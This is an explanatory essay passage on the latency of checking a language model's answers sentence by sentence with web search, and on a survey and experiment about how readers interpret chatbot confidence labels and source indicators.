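How long a reader would wait depends on the speed of the model and the search. Suppose the model writes 50 tokens per second, each new call to it takes 0.3 seconds to return its first token, and a search takes 0.3 seconds. The system holds back a 25-token sentence, finds one doubtful detail, checks it and rewrites the sentence.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Write the sentence (25 tokens) | 0.5 s |
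| Turn the doubtful detail into a question (15 tokens) | 0.6 s |
| Search | 0.3 s |
| Read the results and answer the question (5 tokens) | 0.4 s |
| Rewrite the sentence (25 tokens) | 0.8 s |
| Total | 2.6 s |

If the detail turns out to be right, the system skips the rewriting and releases the sentence after 1.8 seconds. A sentence with no doubtful detail takes 0.5 seconds. Checking two details one after the other would add 1.3 seconds, while checking them at the same time would add almost no time but double the number of searches.

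For a ten-sentence answer, the total depends mostly on whether the model keeps writing during the checks. In the next table, one sentence is false and the system catches it. The system checks either three suspicious sentences, including the false one, or all ten.

| Design | Time to the complete answer |
|---|---|
| No checks | 5.0 s |
| Check three sentences, stop writing each time | 9.7 s |
| Check all ten, stop writing each time | 18.8 s |
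| Check three sentences, keep writing meanwhile | 7.1 s |
| Check all ten, keep writing meanwhile | 8.4 s |

The last two designs discard whatever the model wrote after the false sentence, about 65 tokens in this case, and continue from the corrected sentence. The fourth row assumes that the suspicious sentences are not near the end. Checking only the suspicious sentences saves about nine seconds if the model has to stop for each check, but little more than one second if it doesn't. In a system that checks in the background, token probabilities would therefore mainly reduce the number of searches and model calls.

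These delays may matter less to someone who reads the answer as it appears. If they take five seconds to read each sentence, even the slowest design delivers sentences faster than they can read them, so they mainly notice a longer wait for the first one. Someone who skims to the end for a single figure has to wait the full time, as does a program that needs the whole answer before it can continue.

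Faster models would shorten some steps. According to OpenAI's changelog, one mode runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times faster than normal. If the full speedup applied to every token in the budget but not to the search or the start of each call, the total for a repaired sentence would fall from 2.6 to 1.3 seconds. OpenAI also offers a Decisions interface, which returns short answers in a fixed format ten times faster than its main interface and accepts up to 400 questions per request. A developer could use it to check whether the search results support each doubtful detail.

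Real systems may be much slower than this example, which assumes that one short search settles each question. EVER, for instance, took minutes to write a biography.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, the model sometimes pauses for several seconds in the middle of an answer while classifiers look for signs of misuse in cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI evidently considers a delay of that length acceptable for some requests. The guide describes no similar pause for checking facts, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI doesn't use probabilities for that purpose, because a company can read its own models' probabilities without sharing them with customers or announcing how it uses them.

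### What readers make of a confidence label

A system that lacks the time or evidence to settle a doubtful statement can still warn the reader. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied how people understand such warnings. They interviewed eight people in the United States, surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI at least once a month, and ran an experiment with 5,151 more.

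The interviewees all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what that meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so no further checking was needed. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Token probabilities come close to only the first meaning, and only if the model is well calibrated.

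In the survey, 79% of respondents said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, compared with 59% for everyday information and 42% for games and role-playing. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. Respondents more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources.

Each participant in the experiment saw a screenshot of one question with either a right or a wrong answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. For example, the wrong answer about the snake plant was to water it every day and keep it in direct sunlight.

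The researchers compared six versions of the screen:

- no indicator;
- a small label reading high or low confidence;
- the same information in a more prominent bubble;
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%;
- icons for the sources;
- source icons with a sentence that expressed high or low confidence.

Warren and colleagues assigned the confidence levels themselves, so a wrong answer was as likely to be labeled high-confidence as a right one. The experiment therefore measures how people react to a label, not whether labels based on token probabilities would help them find errors.

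Participants rated the accuracy of answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers shown with high confidence averaged 3.77, and those shown with low confidence averaged 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77, and incorrect ones 3.62. The two effects did not interact significantly, so participants would have rated a wrong answer with high confidence about as accurate as a right answer with low confidence. An unreliable confidence label can therefore cancel out readers' slight ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

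The differences between types of indicator were small. Confidence labels and source icons produced slightly more initial trust than percentages, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. Ratings often did not differ from those of people who saw no indicator.

After the researchers told participants whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer significantly affected trust or overall impressions of the chatbot. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. Warren and colleagues conclude that such indicators may have limited impact in practice. But people who use a chatbot for information usually have no one to tell them the right answer, so the ratings participants gave before being told are closer to how people would use an indicator.

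Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after a high-confidence display and 0.41 after a low-confidence one. This may be partly because people who saw high confidence started with more trust and so had more of it to lose. Interviewees also said that a wrong answer with high confidence would bother them much more than a right answer with low confidence. One said, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again." The researchers therefore suggest that developers err on the side of showing too little confidence.

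That advice is hard to apply to token probabilities. Post-training tends to raise them, so a raw probability shown as "97% confident" would often be too high. Rescaling the numbers or underlining the least certain details would be safer, but underlining more details also causes more false alarms.

One interviewee suggested highlighting the parts of an answer that the reader should check, which is close to what a token-level detector can provide. The experiment did not test this, because each participant saw a single indicator for the whole answer. Warren and colleagues review earlier studies of highlighting, which had mixed results. Do and colleagues found that marking the factuality of passages made answers easier to validate and increased trust. Another study found that highlighting uncertain passages made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject correct ones.

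If a chatbot is usually right, a detector based on token entropy would mostly highlight correct details. Readers might learn to ignore the highlights, or come to doubt much that is true.

Highlighting the code that programmers were likely to edit has also helped them finish their work faster. Such a system predicts what the user will want to change, which is not necessarily the text to which the model gave a low probability.
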